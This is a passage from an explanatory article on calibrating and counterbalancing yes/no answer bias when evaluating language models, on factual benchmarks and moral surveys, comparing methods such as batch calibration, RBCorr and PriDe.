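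Estienne, Ferrer and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Calibration through Prior Adaptation for Text Classification using Large Language Models*, make the hidden choice explicit. Their formula removes the model's average tendency to give an answer and puts a target share in its place:

corrected P(y) ∝ P(y | question) × target share of y / model's average P(y)

This makes the same 40 errors as batch calibration if the target is 50% yes, but changes none of the 100 answers if the target is the true share of 20%. The evaluator therefore needs either correct answers for a balanced set or a good estimate of how often each answer is correct. Both are often available for factual tests. In one set of questions that Estienne and colleagues used, 28% asked for a description and 2% for an abbreviation, so aiming for equal shares would have made little sense.

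In a moral survey, the evaluator is trying to find out the target share. Suppose the same 100 scores come from asking a model whether various actions are acceptable. The average of −1.4 could come from a model that has no lean and rates most of the actions unacceptable, or from one that is neutral on average and leans towards "no" by 1.4. Both would produce the same scores, so no calculation on the scores alone can distinguish them. Batch calibration assumes the second explanation, so it would count 60 of the actions as accepted, compared with ten in the raw answers.

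A flip pair would distinguish the two models. If both were asked whether each action is *un*acceptable, the first would average +1.4, while the second would still average −1.4.

### Models that hide their probabilities or reason first

Many commercial models don't expose token probabilities. Bhatt and Ivanova suggest that evaluators could estimate them by sampling answers repeatedly at a high temperature, but expect this to be less precise. The estimates are least reliable for near-certain answers. A model that answers "no" in 40 out of 40 samples could easily have a 5% probability of answering "yes", or a one-in-a-million probability. The scores would be about −3 and −14, and a correction of +4 would change only the first to a "yes".

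Reasoning before the answer causes a different problem. Once a model has written "so the action is wrong", the next "no" may have a probability of 99.9%, which is a score of about −7, so adding 1.4 doesn't change the answer. If the lean had an effect, it influenced which argument the model wrote, and the final token's probability no longer shows how close the decision was. Bhatt and Ivanova leave reasoning to future work.

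Even for short answers, a model's token scores can disagree with the text it writes. Guo and Yuan compared the two in 1,502 conditions, and the shares of each label differed by less than ten percentage points in 88% of them. But one model wrote "true" for 69% to 99% of the texts, while its token scores, read before it wrote anything, picked the right label 65% to 94% of the time. It was a diffusion model, which fills in a whole answer over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Guo and Yuan also tried correcting three such models during those passes, and they count only four clean repairs in 96 conditions, although some of the 96 needed none.

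Label length also complicates calibration. "Not acceptable" has more tokens than "acceptable", and each additional token lowers the label's total probability. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most calibration methods handle only single-token labels, and extends contextual calibration to the probability of the full label.

### Calibration or counterbalancing?

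Counterbalancing needs neither an answer key nor token probabilities, but it takes far more computation. The table compares the methods for a test with 10,000 questions.

| Method | Extra model calls | Known answers | Token probabilities | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | 3 | None | Needed | An empty input shows the same lean as real questions |
| Batch calibration | 0 | None | Needed | The correct answers are about evenly split |
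| RBCorr | 0 | About 100 | Needed | The calibration questions resemble the rest |
| Opposite wordings | 10,000 | None | Not needed | The wordings are true opposites |
| Opposite wordings, both label mappings, both orders | 70,000 | None | Not needed | The same, and the model follows the label instructions |

RBCorr is the obvious choice for a large factual benchmark on an open model, as long as the evaluator estimates the correction separately for each model, dataset and prompt. A developer with human-labelled outputs can do the same for an LLM judge.

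An evaluator can also combine the two approaches. PriDe, a method for multiple-choice questions, reorders the options on some of the questions to estimate the model's preference for each letter, then removes that preference from the rest. Bhatt and Ivanova compared RBCorr with PriDe on four Llama 2 models, using the version of PriDe that adds the least computation (15%). Each method reduced bias more than the other on two of the models.

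The same method might work for a large moral survey. The evaluator would ask a sample of the questions with both wordings, estimate the average lean, and subtract it from the results for the other questions, without needing to know any correct answers. But because the pull towards a word varies between dilemmas, subtracting one average would correct some questions too much and others too little. With only a few dozen dilemmas, the evaluator can easily ask every question both ways.
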